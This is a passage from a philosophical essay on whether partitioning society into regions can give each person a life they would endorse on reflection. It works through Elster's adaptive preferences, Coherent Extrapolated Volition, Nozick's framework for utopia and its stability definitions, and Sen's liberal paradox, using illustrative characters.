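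Values can also change because of what people can't have. The social theorist Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. He distinguished the fox from someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, as a Stoic might, because the fox neither notices nor chooses the change. A woman who has never been able to leave her village and says she wouldn't want to may have adapted in the same way, or she may simply like the village.

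Elster proposed two ways of telling these apart. If people know they are free to leave and still want to stay, they don't want it out of necessity. If someone prefers the country while living there, comes to prefer the city after moving, and would switch back on returning, the preference just depends on what is available. If they would still prefer the city after returning, they have probably learned something. A partition with open borders looks good by the first test because it gives everyone somewhere else to go, but it helps only people who know about the other regions and can picture living in them.

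### One person, two verdicts

Suppose Ines grew up in a lay community attached to Agnes's order and has kept its rule all her life. At 25 she decides to think seriously about whether to stay. She could do this while living in the community, spending five years reading the rule's sharpest critics, writing to people who left and arguing with the abbess, after which she endorses the life more firmly than before. Or she could start with a year in Felix's city, where she finds work, makes friends who have never heard of the rule, and by the end can't believe she ever thought of going back.

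The city may have given Ines information she lacked inside. To remove that difference, suppose each Ines also completes the other's course. After her five years, the Ines who began inside spends a year in the city, finds it lively and shallow, and goes home. The Ines who began in the city then spends five years under the rule with the same books and the same abbess, finds it beautiful and stifling, and leaves. Both have now had the same kinds of experience, and neither has made a factual mistake. Both also pass Elster's check, since each kept her preference after a long stay in the other place.

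Each can also dismiss the other's view by pointing to what shaped it. The one who stayed thinks that a year of noise ruined the other's attention before it had matured, while the one who left thinks that five more years of silence kept the other's mind from opening. Railton foresaw this kind of problem. He hoped that people's fully informed desires would be definite, because a large change in belief can be broken into small ones with fairly predictable effects. But this works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter in the end. He admitted that this was a big "if", and for Ines the order does matter.

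A more elaborate procedure might settle it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal for a superintelligent system. In the version for one person, the system works out what you would want if you knew more, thought faster and were more the person you wish you were. In the simplest case, you ask for box A because you want a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so the system gives you box B. The version for humanity also assumes that people grow closer together as they develop, and the system acts where their wishes end up agreeing.

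Yudkowsky expected harder cases and named three problems the result can have. "Distance" is how far the result lies from anything the present person could understand or accept. "Muddle" is conflict within the person's wishes. "Spread" is how much the result varies between equally faithful runs of the procedure. Ines's problem is spread, and making her more like the person she wishes she were won't reduce it, because the Ines who began inside wishes she were more obedient, while the Ines who began in the city wishes she were braver.

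Yudkowsky's definition also requires the system to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish it to. In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that instructions of this kind can't pick out one correct procedure. Facts alone don't determine how much weight Ines should give to her intuitions against a tidy principle, or whether she should decide in a calm mood or a passionate one. A certain novel might reliably turn altruists into egoists without containing any false statements, and no further fact determines whether a good process of reflection includes reading it.

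The procedure could instead be the one Ines now favours. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as about how to live, and even if she isn't, the procedure she favours could be a mistake. Agnes, for example, might accept only reflection done in prayer and under the rule. That would give her a very definite answer, since the method nearly guarantees it, but it would also keep her from discovering that she was wrong. Stricter limits on reflection make its result more definite but less informative.

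Asking which procedure a better-reflected Ines would choose doesn't help either, because someone first has to decide how she should reflect to become that Ines. Both versions of her approve of how they reached their views, but so would a person whom a skilful recruiter had converted to nearly anything, so this approval is a very weak test. A panel of ten copies of Ines could check each step, and a larger panel could check the first, but there is no natural point at which to stop adding panels.

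Carlsmith thinks reflection can still help. Different procedures might agree, and even where they don't, they rule out a great deal. No plausible version of Ines wants to spend her life eating bricks, to use his example, or to live in a region that tortures cats. He thinks that where her possible selves disagree, she has to choose which to listen to, and that this choice partly makes her who she is. If he is right, there is no complete fact about which life Ines would endorse until she has made some of these choices, so nobody can work it out for her in advance.

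### What disagreement does for partition

If reflection eventually led everybody to endorse the same kind of society, there would be little need for separate regions. Agreement about values alone would remove many of the reasons for separating people, but people with the same values may still need different surroundings.

Forethought thinks such agreement is unlikely unless there are moral facts that draw people towards them. An ethical view needs many settings that reflection has no obvious way to fix, which Forethought calls free parameters. Suppose two people both end up as classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what sizes and types of brain produce the most pleasure from a given amount of energy. Many of the candidates are experiences nobody has ever had. Forethought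 compares reaching agreement, if the experiences themselves have no objective mark of value, to two people picking the same needle from an astronomically large haystack.

People who aren't classical utilitarians have more of these settings to choose, such as how much knowledge is worth relative to friendship and whether the tenth friend adds as much as the first. The method of reflection also has settings, including how far people will let it move them from their starting point.

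This is a strong argument against expecting exact agreement, which matters if a slight difference in the recipe loses most of the possible value. It is a weaker argument about how people want to live. Two people who would fill distant galaxies with different experiences may be perfectly happy living in the same valley. Most residents don't need a region to match their ideals exactly.

The argument also raises a problem for anyone who uses it to support partition, because the settings that make two people's views diverge can also make separate runs of one person's reflection diverge. Forethought describes reflection as an at least partly random walk. Suppose each step moves a person's views one unit in a random direction on a flat surface. After 10,000 steps, two people who began 10 units apart will typically end about 141.8 units apart. Two runs of one person's reflection, starting from the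 same point, will typically end about 141.4 units apart. If reflection worked this way, giving Felix the region Agnes would endorse would be hardly any worse than giving him the result of a randomly chosen run of his own reflection.

Suppose each person's character also pushes their views steadily in one direction, by a tenth of a unit per step. Two people whose characters push in opposite directions will end about 2,000 units apart, while two runs of one person's reflection will still end only about 141 apart. Partition then makes excellent sense, because different people's conclusions vary far more than one person's do from run to run. So for the proposal to work, where reflection leads must depend much more on individual character than on luck or on arguments that pull everyone the same way. Nobody knows how far real people meet that condition, and it probably varies from person to person.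 Runa, for example, might always end up endorsing life in some wilderness, whatever she read first.

Forethought expects advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, from different starting points and by different methods, each covering the equivalent of millions of years. If so, Ines could see how often she ended up in the order, but she might not care about the result. Forethought suspects that many people would find their idealised selves undesirably alien, and compares explaining such a self's reasons to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. If Ines rejects the exercise once she sees where it leads, it arguably wasn't a process she accepted.

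The existence of moral facts wouldn't necessarily make premise 1 true either. It would make people more likely to end up with the same beliefs about what is good, but Forethought expects the correct view to seem very weird to most people. Agnes might come to believe that the best life for her was constant bliss in a machine, and still not want it.

### A life among those a person could endorse

A defender of partition can reply that premise 1 requires only a definite enough life. Ines's region need only offer her one of the lives she could endorse, and she can move if her views change. Railton's remark about ties supports this reply. If Agnes would be equally glad to live in any of four orders, she loses nothing by having no single best one.

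Each of Ines's reflective selves, though, thinks the other is wasting her life. If a region qualifies when at least one route of reflection would lead her to approve of it, almost any region qualifies, including the skilful recruiter's. But there may be no region that qualifies for her if every reasonable route must lead to approval.

Something in between seems best, but it requires another choice, between the life a person endorses most often and the one that most versions of her could accept. Suppose Ines runs a hundred reflections by methods she accepts. She endorses the order in 55 of them and the city in 35. In the other 10 she prefers a guesthouse at the edge of the order, where people keep the rule in winter and travel in summer. The order is the most common result, but all 35 versions of her who chose the city consider it a disaster. Few versions prefer the guesthouse, but 90 could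 live there without regret. Choosing it would be cautious and kind, but it would also be a compromise between versions of Ines, like the one that gave Agnes silence for only part of the night when she shared a town with Felix and Runa.

The freedom to move works better for changes of mind that happen over time. If Ines joins the order at 25 and comes to dislike it at 40, her years there may have been good, and she can still move to the city. No single town could offer her both lives. But some lives lose their point if the person treats them as trials. A vow that Agnes could take back whenever she liked might not be the vow she wants to make, and a marriage or a child is hard to fit into a ten-year stay.

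Moving also helps only people whose views change. Every region shapes the people who live in it, so Ines may stay in the order for fifty years because living there maintains her approval of it, even though a year elsewhere would have ended that approval. If she settled in the city instead, she could be stuck in the same way. She would not feel that anything was wrong in either case.

Even if Ines moved every time her views shifted, she might endorse each stage of her life at the time without endorsing her life as a whole. By 80, she could have lived in six regions and sincerely endorsed each while she was there, but still wish she had stayed somewhere long enough to become really good at something.

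## Nozick's test: a world nobody would rather leave

Ines's case shows how hard it can be to tell which life a person would endorse. Nozick's model of utopia avoids that difficulty because it needs no account of ideal reflection. A world passes his test if nobody in it would rather live somewhere else.

Nozick first presented the model at a philosophy conference in 1969. It starts from the puzzle that utopia is supposed to be the best possible world for all of us, but the world that is best for Agnes isn't best for Felix. To find a sense in which a world could be best for everyone in it, Nozick supposes that each person can create worlds by imagining them.

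Suppose Felix imagines a city with a thousand fans who attend every concert he gives. Imagining the city creates it, with Felix and all the fans in it, and the fans needn't be people who already exist. But each fan can also imagine a world and move there. One would rather play than listen, so she imagines a world where she has her own band and goes there. Others leave too, until Felix has no audience. He can then imagine another city and move there, but its inhabitants can also leave.

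If this process ever ends, it ends in stable worlds, where everyone chooses to stay because they can't imagine another world that they would rather live in and that they believe would last. Nozick calls a world an "association" if anyone may leave it for any other world, and an "east-berlin" if it stops some of its people from leaving.

### What the imaginer may not do

Felix could cheat by imagining fans who want only to hear him sing. They would never leave, because no other world could offer them anything better. In Nozick's version of the problem, someone imagines slaves whose greatest wish is to be slaves in that particular world.

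Nozick therefore forbids anyone to describe a world in such a way that it logically follows that its inhabitants most want to live there, or most want to live with a certain person and obey him. Felix might try to get round this by giving his fans a childhood that conditions them to adore him, so Nozick also rules out anything that the imaginer knows would cause such wants. In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader suggests the simpler rule of generating the inhabitants at random. Felix would then have to keep trying until he found people who happened to like his concerts.

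The restriction still allows some unpleasant worlds. An imaginer may suppose that everyone accepts a general principle, such as equal shares for all. Anyone who disagrees can leave, so the principle lasts only if everyone who stays accepts it. Nozick admits that such a principle might be atrocious. Bader adds that the model is a test only of a world's institutions, so people could be miserable in a stable world for other reasons. Everyone in a fishing village might think its laws perfect and still grieve for a drowned crew.

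### Why people are admitted

Nozick counts an association as stable only if no smaller group within it could make all its members better off by leaving together. Felix therefore can't be an absolute monarch who exploits everyone else, because the others would do better in a copy of the same world without him. For the same reason, a stable association can't include any group that the rest would be better off without. Economists use a closely related idea, the core, which is the set of outcomes that no group can improve on for all its members by acting alone.

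Nozick then argues that people in a stable association receive what they contribute to it. Suppose an order values Agnes's singing and cooking at 10 points. It won't admit her if her upkeep would take 11 points from the other members, but it might offer her upkeep worth 4. A second order that values her equally could offer 6, and a third could offer 8. The orders can't agree to keep the offer low, because Agnes can always imagine another order to bid for her. Competition should therefore raise her share to 10, her marginal contribution: the difference her presence makes to the others.

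That conclusion can't hold for everyone when people depend on one another. Suppose two singers earn 10 together and nothing separately. Each has a marginal contribution of 10, so paying both in full would take 20, but they have only 10 to share. If there are plenty of equally good singers, a singer who demands 6 will lose their partner to someone offering an even split. Each ends up with 5, half of their marginal contribution, even though everybody is free to leave.

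Susumu Cato and Hun Chung examine the question more generally in *A Formal Theory of Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2025). According to the abstract, which Pivato (2026) circulated for the *Online Social Choice and Welfare Seminar*, people in a stable framework may receive far less than their marginal contribution, and such a framework could make exploitation permanent. Freedom to leave guarantees Agnes only what her best alternative offers, which may be much less than she contributes.

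People can also get more from a community than the others give up for them. Agnes may love hearing forty voices at evening prayer, and the other nuns lose nothing by letting her listen. Nozick thinks this makes stable worlds more likely. If people cared only about being appreciated, each would look for a world of inferior companions who couldn't do without them. But most people would gain more from talented companions, so he concludes that nobody will choose a world just to be its most valued member.

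### Four people and ten hours

A small example shows why people with different priorities may form more than one community. Agnes and her friend Clara prefer quiet to music, while Felix and his drummer Otto prefer music. Each community has ten hours a day to divide between quiet and music. Agnes gets 0.9 points from each hour of quiet and 0.1 from each hour of music, while Clara gets 0.8 and 0.2. Felix's points are the reverse of Agnes's, and Otto's are the reverse of Clara's. Everyone also gets one point for each other person in their community.

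| Arrangement | Agnes | Clara | Felix | Otto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone, with the hours they prefer | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| One town, five quiet hours | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One town, ten quiet hours | 12 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Agnes with Felix and Clara with Otto, five quiet hours each | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Agnes with Clara in quiet, Felix with Otto in music | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

Living alone isn't stable, because each person gains a point by joining the friend who shares their tastes. A single town with five quiet hours isn't stable either, because each pair would do better by leaving. However the town divides its hours, at least one pair would gain by leaving. Agnes and Clara both gain if it has fewer than about 6.7 quiet hours, and Felix and Otto both gain if it has more than about 3.3.

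A town of three fails too, because two of its members want one thing and the third wants the other. Any hours that would keep Felix in a town with Agnes and Clara would make Agnes better off alone. The arrangement in the last row is the only one that no group of the four would leave. Another companion would add a point, but the hours needed to attract that person would take away many more from the original pair.

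These people form two communities because they value matching hours more than additional company. If each companion were worth two points, one town with five quiet hours would give everyone 11. Agnes and Clara would get 11 and 10 by leaving together, so they would have no reason to go. A single town could therefore also be stable, even though its members have different values.

### Must the better world be one that would last?

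Agnes has 10 points in the last row, but she can imagine a town where all four keep ten quiet hours and she has 12. That town wouldn't last, because Felix and Otto would leave, but it isn't obvious whether that should matter.

On the non-circular definition, a world is stable if nobody in it can imagine a better world. Agnes can, so her community with Clara isn't stable. Neither is any other arrangement of these four people, because Agnes and Felix would each prefer a full town run their own way. On the circular definition, a world is stable if nobody in it can imagine a better world that is *also stable*. Agnes and Clara's community is then stable, because the town Agnes prefers would lose half its people and so isn't stable itself.

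Nozick uses the circular version because it requires less of a community, which only has to satisfy its members better than the imaginable worlds that would survive, rather than every world they can imagine. But this explains stability in terms of stability, and Nozick says that the circular explanation "won't do". He considers replacing it with the idea of a group that will last because nobody will leave it, but finds that idea too loosely connected to theory to show whether such groups exist.

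Bader thinks the circularity is harmless, because we can apply the definition step by step. A world is stable if nobody in it prefers another world, or if every world they prefer is unstable. A preferred world is unstable if somebody in it would rather be in a further world that is stable. The same definition applies to the further world, and so on. If the chain reaches a world where nobody prefers another, we can work backwards and classify the others.

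Bader accepts that some chains may go on for ever. They can also be circular, like the one in the example above. Agnes and Clara's community is stable if the all-quiet town is unstable. That town is unstable if Felix and Otto's community is stable, which depends on an all-music town being unstable. The all-music town is unstable if Agnes and Clara's community is stable. Here the only consistent set of answers for the four worlds makes both pairs stable and both towns unstable. But the definition doesn't guarantee exactly one consistent set in every case.

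Cato and Chung had already argued against the circular definition in *Stable Dystopia* (*Analysis*, 2024). They prove four theorems, named for indeterminacy, stable dystopia, "nobody's utopia" and redundancy, and conclude that the non-circular definition is the right one. Simple examples can show how each problem arises, but they do not replace the formal proofs.

Even with only two possible worlds, the definition may not determine which is stable. Suppose Agnes and Felix live in both worlds, one quiet and one loud, and Agnes prefers the quiet one while Felix prefers the loud one. If the quiet world is stable, the loud one isn't, because Agnes would leave it for the quiet one. Felix then has no stable world to leave for, which confirms that the quiet world is stable. But if we start by supposing that the loud world is stable, the same reasoning confirms that instead. With three worlds, there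 may be no consistent answer at all. This happens if someone in the first world would leave only for the second, someone in the second only for the third, and someone in the third only for the first.

Under the circular definition, a stable world can be a dystopia. Suppose there are three possible worlds. In the first, Agnes lives alone in a freezing hut, which she scores at 1. In the second, she shares a farmhouse with Felix, which she scores at 9 and he scores at 6. In the third, Felix lives alone in a studio, which he scores at 7. The studio is stable because Felix would not leave it, and the farmhouse is unstable because he would leave it for the studio. The farmhouse is the only world Agnes prefers to the hut, so the definition makes the hut stable even though she hates it.

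The hut is also nobody's utopia, since its only inhabitant doesn't think it is the best world she could live in. A less grim stable world can have the same defect. If Agnes scored the hut at 8, it would be a decent place to live, but she would still prefer the farmhouse.

The words "also stable" are redundant when everyone has a favourite world that all its other inhabitants would also refuse to leave. Anyone who prefers another world to their own will then also prefer their favourite, which is stable on either definition, so the two definitions give the same answers. Agnes could have such a favourite if she could imagine as many lovers of quiet as she needed and company stopped adding value after, say, eleven companions.

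The additional words therefore matter when suitable companions are limited, which is also when they can allow the hut to pass the test. Cato and Chung are right that the circular definition doesn't capture the best possible world. But the stricter definition has a serious drawback for anyone who wants to use it on Earth, because it rejects every arrangement of Agnes, Clara, Felix and Otto, including one that serves them all well. The looser test can still show that people have no better home that would last, but not that they approve of the one they have.

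### Staying for bad reasons

In the model, people move to another world by imagining it, and one world affects another only by attracting its inhabitants. Nozick lists several ways real communities differ from imagined ones: people can't create the companions they want, communities interfere with one another, finding out about other places and moving there takes time, effort or money, and some communities try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

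The difficulty of moving can be enough to keep people in a region they don't prefer, so staying doesn't show that they approve of it. Suppose Clara scores her present region at 6 and another at 9, but the difficulty of moving would take 4 points off the second score. She stays. Her neighbour also stays, because he scores their region at 9 and can't think of anywhere better. Population figures count them both as residents, although only the neighbour is living where he most wants to be.

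Coercion can have the same effect. If raiders from a neighbouring region control the only road out of Runa's valley, a companion who wants to leave may stay for fear of them. Bader therefore changes the test for real communities. Stability shows that a community is utopian only if nobody is forcing its members to stay and they would stay even if moving were free.

He also lists cases that neither condition covers. One is a failure to coordinate. Suppose twenty families each score their noisy town at 6. Each would score an empty valley at 9 if all twenty moved there, but at 2 if it went alone. Even if moving is free and everyone knows what the others want, no family will go unless it trusts the rest to follow. People may also stay because of a false belief. Felix might turn down a better city because he wrongly thinks it is about to collapse. Others may stay through weakness of will. Agnes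 might intend every spring for thirty years to go back to her order, but never leave the festival.

These corrections make the test much harder to use. An official can count how many people leave a region, but can't observe how many would leave if travel were free, their information were accurate and they had the willpower to do what they thought best. Low emigration is weak evidence of approval when leaving is difficult and better evidence when leaving is easier, but even when travel is free, people may still be misinformed or lack willpower.

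Making the real world more like the model in one respect may not help. Nozick warns that when we can't meet all the conditions of an ideal, meeting as many as possible isn't always the best choice. For example, cheap travel would help Clara if she knew what other regions were like. But if people could lie to newcomers about their regions, cheap travel might just bring more people to the regions with the most skilful liars.

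### Passing the test by killing or brainwashing

A deeper problem would remain even if moving were free and everyone were well informed. The test applies only to the people who are present and to what they want at the time. Bader points out that rulers could therefore make a region pass by killing everyone who would rather live elsewhere.

Suppose a region has 100 residents and 10 of them want to leave, so it fails the test. If its rulers let the 10 go, the remaining 90 are content and the region passes. If the rulers shoot the 10 instead, the other 90 may be just as content, in which case the killings have changed the region's result from a fail to a pass.

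The rulers could also make the region pass the test without losing any inhabitants, by brainwashing the 10 dissenters into thinking it was the best place they could possibly live. Nozick's restriction on imagined worlds was meant to exclude this kind of manufactured satisfaction, but it limits only how people may describe the inhabitants of a world they are creating, not what a government may do to inhabitants who already exist. The test would therefore let Felix condition a thousand real people to adore him, even though he may not imagine a world containing a thousand fans conditioned that way.

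It also doesn't matter how people arrived or whether they could leave. Bader notes that a region can pass the test even if it forced people to enter, provided they now want to stay. It can also pass while forbidding anyone to leave, as long as nobody wants to. The ban makes no difference to the result until somebody's preferences change.

The victims would surely have objected to being brainwashed, and a defender might raise this in reply. But the test is only about which region they would choose now, and after the treatment they would choose the one they are in.

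Ruling out these cases requires conditions on how a region came to have contented residents. Nozick's theory of property has such conditions. It holds that people are entitled to what they own if its first owner acquired it justly and every later transfer was just. Bader observes that the argument for utopia contains nothing similar. It describes the result a region should achieve without limiting how the region may achieve it.

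A direct prohibition on killing would stop a region from removing objections by killing dissenters. It works better than counting everyone who has ever lived there, because then one unhappy resident who died of old age centuries ago would make the region fail for ever. But nothing in the test justifies the prohibition, so it has to rest on a moral claim about what people may do to one another. Bader presents the argument from utopia as one that was supposed to stand without moral premises, so adding this one gives up part of the argument's appeal.

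A condition against brainwashing has to look at people's views before the change, because someone who has been successfully brainwashed may be grateful for it afterwards. A person's approval of a region should therefore count only if it came about through changes they accepted beforehand, knowing roughly how those changes worked. This is close to endorsement on reflection, which already requires a process that the person accepts. Agnes's approval would count if she had trained herself to love silence, but not if a government had put something in her food without her consent.

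The condition isn't a complete safeguard. A patient recruiter could lead Agnes through a hundred small changes, each of which she accepted at the time, to a life she would have rejected with horror at the start. A rule that compared only her first and last views would exclude this, but it would also exclude changes that came from growing wiser. And a child raised in the order has no earlier values to consult, so the condition gives no way to distinguish a good upbringing from successful conditioning.

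## Preferences about how other people live

Nozick's test depends only on where people would rather live. Agnes could be unwilling to leave her order, yet lie awake over what goes on in a region she will never visit. According to premise 2, whether people have the life they would endorse on reflection depends only on their own region. If Agnes, on reflection, would not endorse any life that left the other region as it is, premise 2 is false in her case.

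People care about how strangers live in several ways, and a partition serves some of these concerns much better than others.

| Kind of preference | Example | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for distant victims | Agnes wants the prisoners in a cruel region to stop suffering | The suffering stops |
| Wanting a faith to be universal | Her abbess wants everyone to pray as the order does | Everyone converts |
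| Wanting to rank above others | Felix wants to be the finest singer alive | Every other singer is worse |
| Wanting something to survive | Runa wants her grandmother's language to survive | At least one region speaks it |
| Wanting nobody to do a certain thing | Otto wants nobody anywhere to make copies of the dead | Nobody does it |

Runa is the easiest to satisfy, since she can teach the language to her companions. Partition may even help her, because a small language lasts longer in a valley that doesn't do all its business with a city. Agnes would also get most of what she wants if the proposal worked, since prisoners who hated their region would have left it.

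The abbess is harder to please, because even one polite refusal disappoints her. Nozick described a gentler wish of the same kind, held by people who want everyone in the world to share a bond of affection and work on a common task, like basketball players who care more about the team than about their own points. Anyone who doesn't want to join leaves that bond incomplete. Otto gets his wish only if nobody wants a copy of a dead relative, and Felix's wish can come true for at most one singer.

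### Why Bader leaves these preferences out

Bader argues that a theory of utopia should count only people's preferences about their own communities. His argument has five steps and doesn't appeal to tolerance or rights.

1. A utopia must be the best possible world for each person in it, by that person's own standards.
2. A world is best for each of them only if it fully satisfies all their relevant preferences at once.
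3. If utopia is to be possible whatever people happen to want, the relevant preferences must therefore be co-satisfiable, meaning that one world could fully satisfy them all, whatever their particular content.
4. The largest co-satisfiable set that isn't arbitrary consists of people's preferences about the community they belong to.
5. Utopia therefore means that everyone belongs to the community they like best, and other-regarding preferences don't count towards it.

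Agnes can have silence in her own region whatever Felix wants in his, but if she also wants silence in Felix's region, they can both be satisfied only if he happens to want it too. Preferences about the common authority have the same problem. If Agnes wants it to ban weapons everywhere and Felix wants it to permit them, they can't both have their way. Bader quotes the objection that even Nozick's minimal state forces its ideals on the communities under it. He accepts this, but replies that any other authority would do the same, and that having no authority would satisfy only anarchists.

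Step 4 has to exclude arbitrary sets because rival sets are easy to invent. We could add Runa's wish about her grandmother's language because nobody objects to it, but then the set would depend on what people happen to want. We could also count Agnes's preferences about the whole galaxy and ignore everyone else's, but that would favour her for no reason.

Bader's set may still be slightly too small. Suppose Clara wants everyone to live in the community they like best. This is a preference about other people, but it can't conflict with anyone's preference about their own community, because satisfying all of those preferences would satisfy hers too. We could therefore count every preference that other people get what they want for themselves, including a good deal of ordinary compassion, without making utopia any harder to achieve.

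A more serious limitation is that the argument shows how much an arrangement could guarantee to everyone, but not that people would be content with that much. Bader's conclusion is about the best community for each person, while the proposal is to give each person the life they would endorse. Someone whose idea of a good life includes what happens elsewhere could live in the best community for them and still not have the life they would endorse.

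### What an imperialist would get

Suppose a religious order includes all three of Nozick's kinds of utopian. Agnes is an existential utopian, who just wants the order to exist. The abbess is a missionary, who wants everyone to join it by choice. Brother Konrad is an imperialist, who would force everyone to join.

A partition gives Agnes, the abbess, everything she wants in this respect. She gets a well-run order and can send preachers to any region that will admit them. But Nozick doubted that missionaries would particularly admire his framework, which also makes room for their rivals.

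Konrad can live in a region that follows the rule strictly and holds a parade every spring to demand the closure of Felix's city. Bader complains that critics have often read Nozick as outlawing communities like this, when the framework only stops them from using force on others. Konrad passes Nozick's test because there is no other community he would rather belong to. But he would prefer a world where his community ruled everyone else, or where the authority let it try. He can't have that unless everyone comes to agree with him, which would leave nobody for his community to conquer.

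Konrad may want to close the city more than Felix wants to live in it, so it isn't obvious why Felix's preference should win. Some critics say Nozick relies on an unstated moral premise here. Bader replies that Nozick doesn't need one, because a world that satisfied Konrad wouldn't be best for Felix and so wouldn't be best for each person. The reply is correct, but it gives Konrad no reason to give up on closing the city, since he never wanted a world that was best for each person.

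Nozick himself described a consistent view of this kind. Someone might think that a certain way of life is best even for corrupt people, that they will never choose it, and that nobody can cure their corruption, so it must be imposed on them forever. If Konrad still believed this after careful reflection, the life he endorsed would include an army to impose that way of life on other people.

### The prude, the lewd reader and the book

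Konrad is a fanatic, but much milder people can create a similar problem. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen imagined two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
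| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The philosopher G. A. Cohen explained these rankings in a summary that appears in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009). Lewd would enjoy reading the book but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. Prude would hate reading it but thinks it is less dangerous in his hands than in Lewd's.

Sen made two assumptions that are hard to reject. One is that people should have the final say over at least some purely personal matters, such as whether to sleep on their back or their belly, whatever others prefer. Here, Prude may decide whether he reads the book or nobody does, and Lewd may decide the same for himself. The other assumption, the Pareto principle, is that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better for society.

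Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so by his right to decide, nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so by his right, Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle, Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it. These three rankings form a circle, so whichever outcome society chooses, one of the others ranks above it.

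Sen proved that the difficulty is general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out, no method of combining people's rankings into a ranking for society can meet all of four conditions:

- It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- It never produces a circle.
- It follows the Pareto principle.
- It gives at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes each.

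The condition about liberty is very weak, since most people would want a say over far more than one pair of outcomes.

Nozick gives a version with four outcomes, W, X, Y and Z, in which the two people's rights concern different outcomes. Suppose Prude ranks them in that order and has the final say between X and Y, while Lewd ranks them Y, Z, W, X and has the final say between Z and W. Both prefer W to X and Y to Z. Prude's right puts X above Y, and Lewd's right puts Z above W. So W is better than X, X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than W.

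### Moving them to separate regions

Perhaps the problem is that Prude and Lewd live too close together. Suppose Prude moves to a region that bans the book, as Nozick's framework would allow, and Lewd moves to one with a copy in every hotel room. Copies are cheap, so both could now read it. Suppose Prude loses one point if he reads the book himself and two if Lewd reads it, while Lewd gains one point if he reads it himself and two if Prude reads it.

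| Who reads the book | Prude's points | Lewd's points |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Only Prude | −1 | 2 |
| Only Lewd | −2 | 1 |
| Both | −3 | 3 |

Prude does better by not reading the book, and Lewd does better by reading it, whatever the other does. If the authority leaves them alone, only Lewd will read it, although each would be a point better off if only Prude did.

So the original circle remains, and the additional copy creates another. In the new circle, Prude and Lewd both prefer that only Prude read the book rather than only Lewd. By Prude's right, it is better for only Lewd to read it than for both to, and by Lewd's right, it is better for both to read it than for only Prude to. Distance doesn't affect any of these comparisons, since Prude could be in another galaxy and still care what Lewd reads.

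Moving does spare Prude the sight of the book in shop windows. Nozick thought this difference important. In a small community, people can't avoid directly encountering what offends them, but in a nation they may only know that somebody somewhere is doing it. He held that even if this knowledge makes people very unhappy, nobody has harmed them or violated their rights. He may be right, but Prude can fail to have the life he would endorse without anyone having wronged him.

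Nozick also thought Sen had misunderstood what a right is. On his view, people use their rights to settle certain facts, not to rank outcomes for society, and society then chooses among the possibilities that remain. If someone with the right to live in New York or Massachusetts chooses Massachusetts, society doesn't need to rank the worlds where that person lives in New York. Similarly, once Prude leaves the book shut and Lewd opens it, society has nothing left to rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several other authors who think Sen's condition is a poor account of rights.

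This is a good answer for the common authority, which can protect both regions without ranking anything. But Prude and Lewd still get an outcome that both like less than another possible one. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle can't hold universally, as Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. If Sen is right, the authority isn't obliged to arrange the outcome that Prude and Lewd both prefer, but a partition still hasn't given them what they want.

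### Discounting, outgrowing, not knowing and bargaining

One response is to ignore preferences like Prude's. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, he thought equal respect requires us to ignore external preferences when assigning goods and opportunities, because counting them would count some people twice.

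Suppose two equally ill people need the last bed in a hospital, and one has ten friends who want her to have it. If everyone's preference counts equally, she wins by eleven to one. But her friends aren't ill, so counting their preferences just counts her need ten more times. An authority that divides resources among regions should avoid this mistake. Otherwise, Konrad could take Felix's city by recruiting enough monks who disapprove of it.

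Dworkin's argument about how to treat people fairly is convincing, but it doesn't support premise 2. Prude's preference remains part of the life he would endorse, even if the authority has excellent reasons to ignore it. The rule would also discard Agnes's concern for prisoners along with Konrad's wish to conquer.

Chang discusses a more selective approach, which economists call laundering preferences, and distinguishes moral, altruistic and antisocial preferences. The authority could count compassionate preferences and exclude spiteful ones. But Konrad thinks his campaign is compassionate, because he believes it saves souls. To exclude his preference, the authority would have to decide that he was wrong about souls, or find a rule that didn't depend on whether he was right.

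People might also outgrow such preferences as they reflect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the paradox disappears if people's preferences are suitably tolerant, and some of Prude's concern seems likely to fade. He thinks the book is dangerous in Lewd's hands, and Lewd thinks it would corrupt Prude. If both learned that the novel usually has little effect on its readers, they might stop caring who read it. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, adds that thinking about the paradox may itself affect how people form their preferences when their lives depend on one another. Prude, for example, might notice that he faces reading a book he hates because he cares what Lewd reads.

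This is not guaranteed, however, and according to Econlib, nosiness is common even in free societies. Reflection can also make people care more about strangers. Many people who campaigned against slavery never met a slave, and careful thought made them less willing to leave slaveholders alone. Reflection would more plausibly weaken concerns that depend on false beliefs and strengthen some of the others. It would be surprising if it removed every concern about distant lives except the ones that help a partition.

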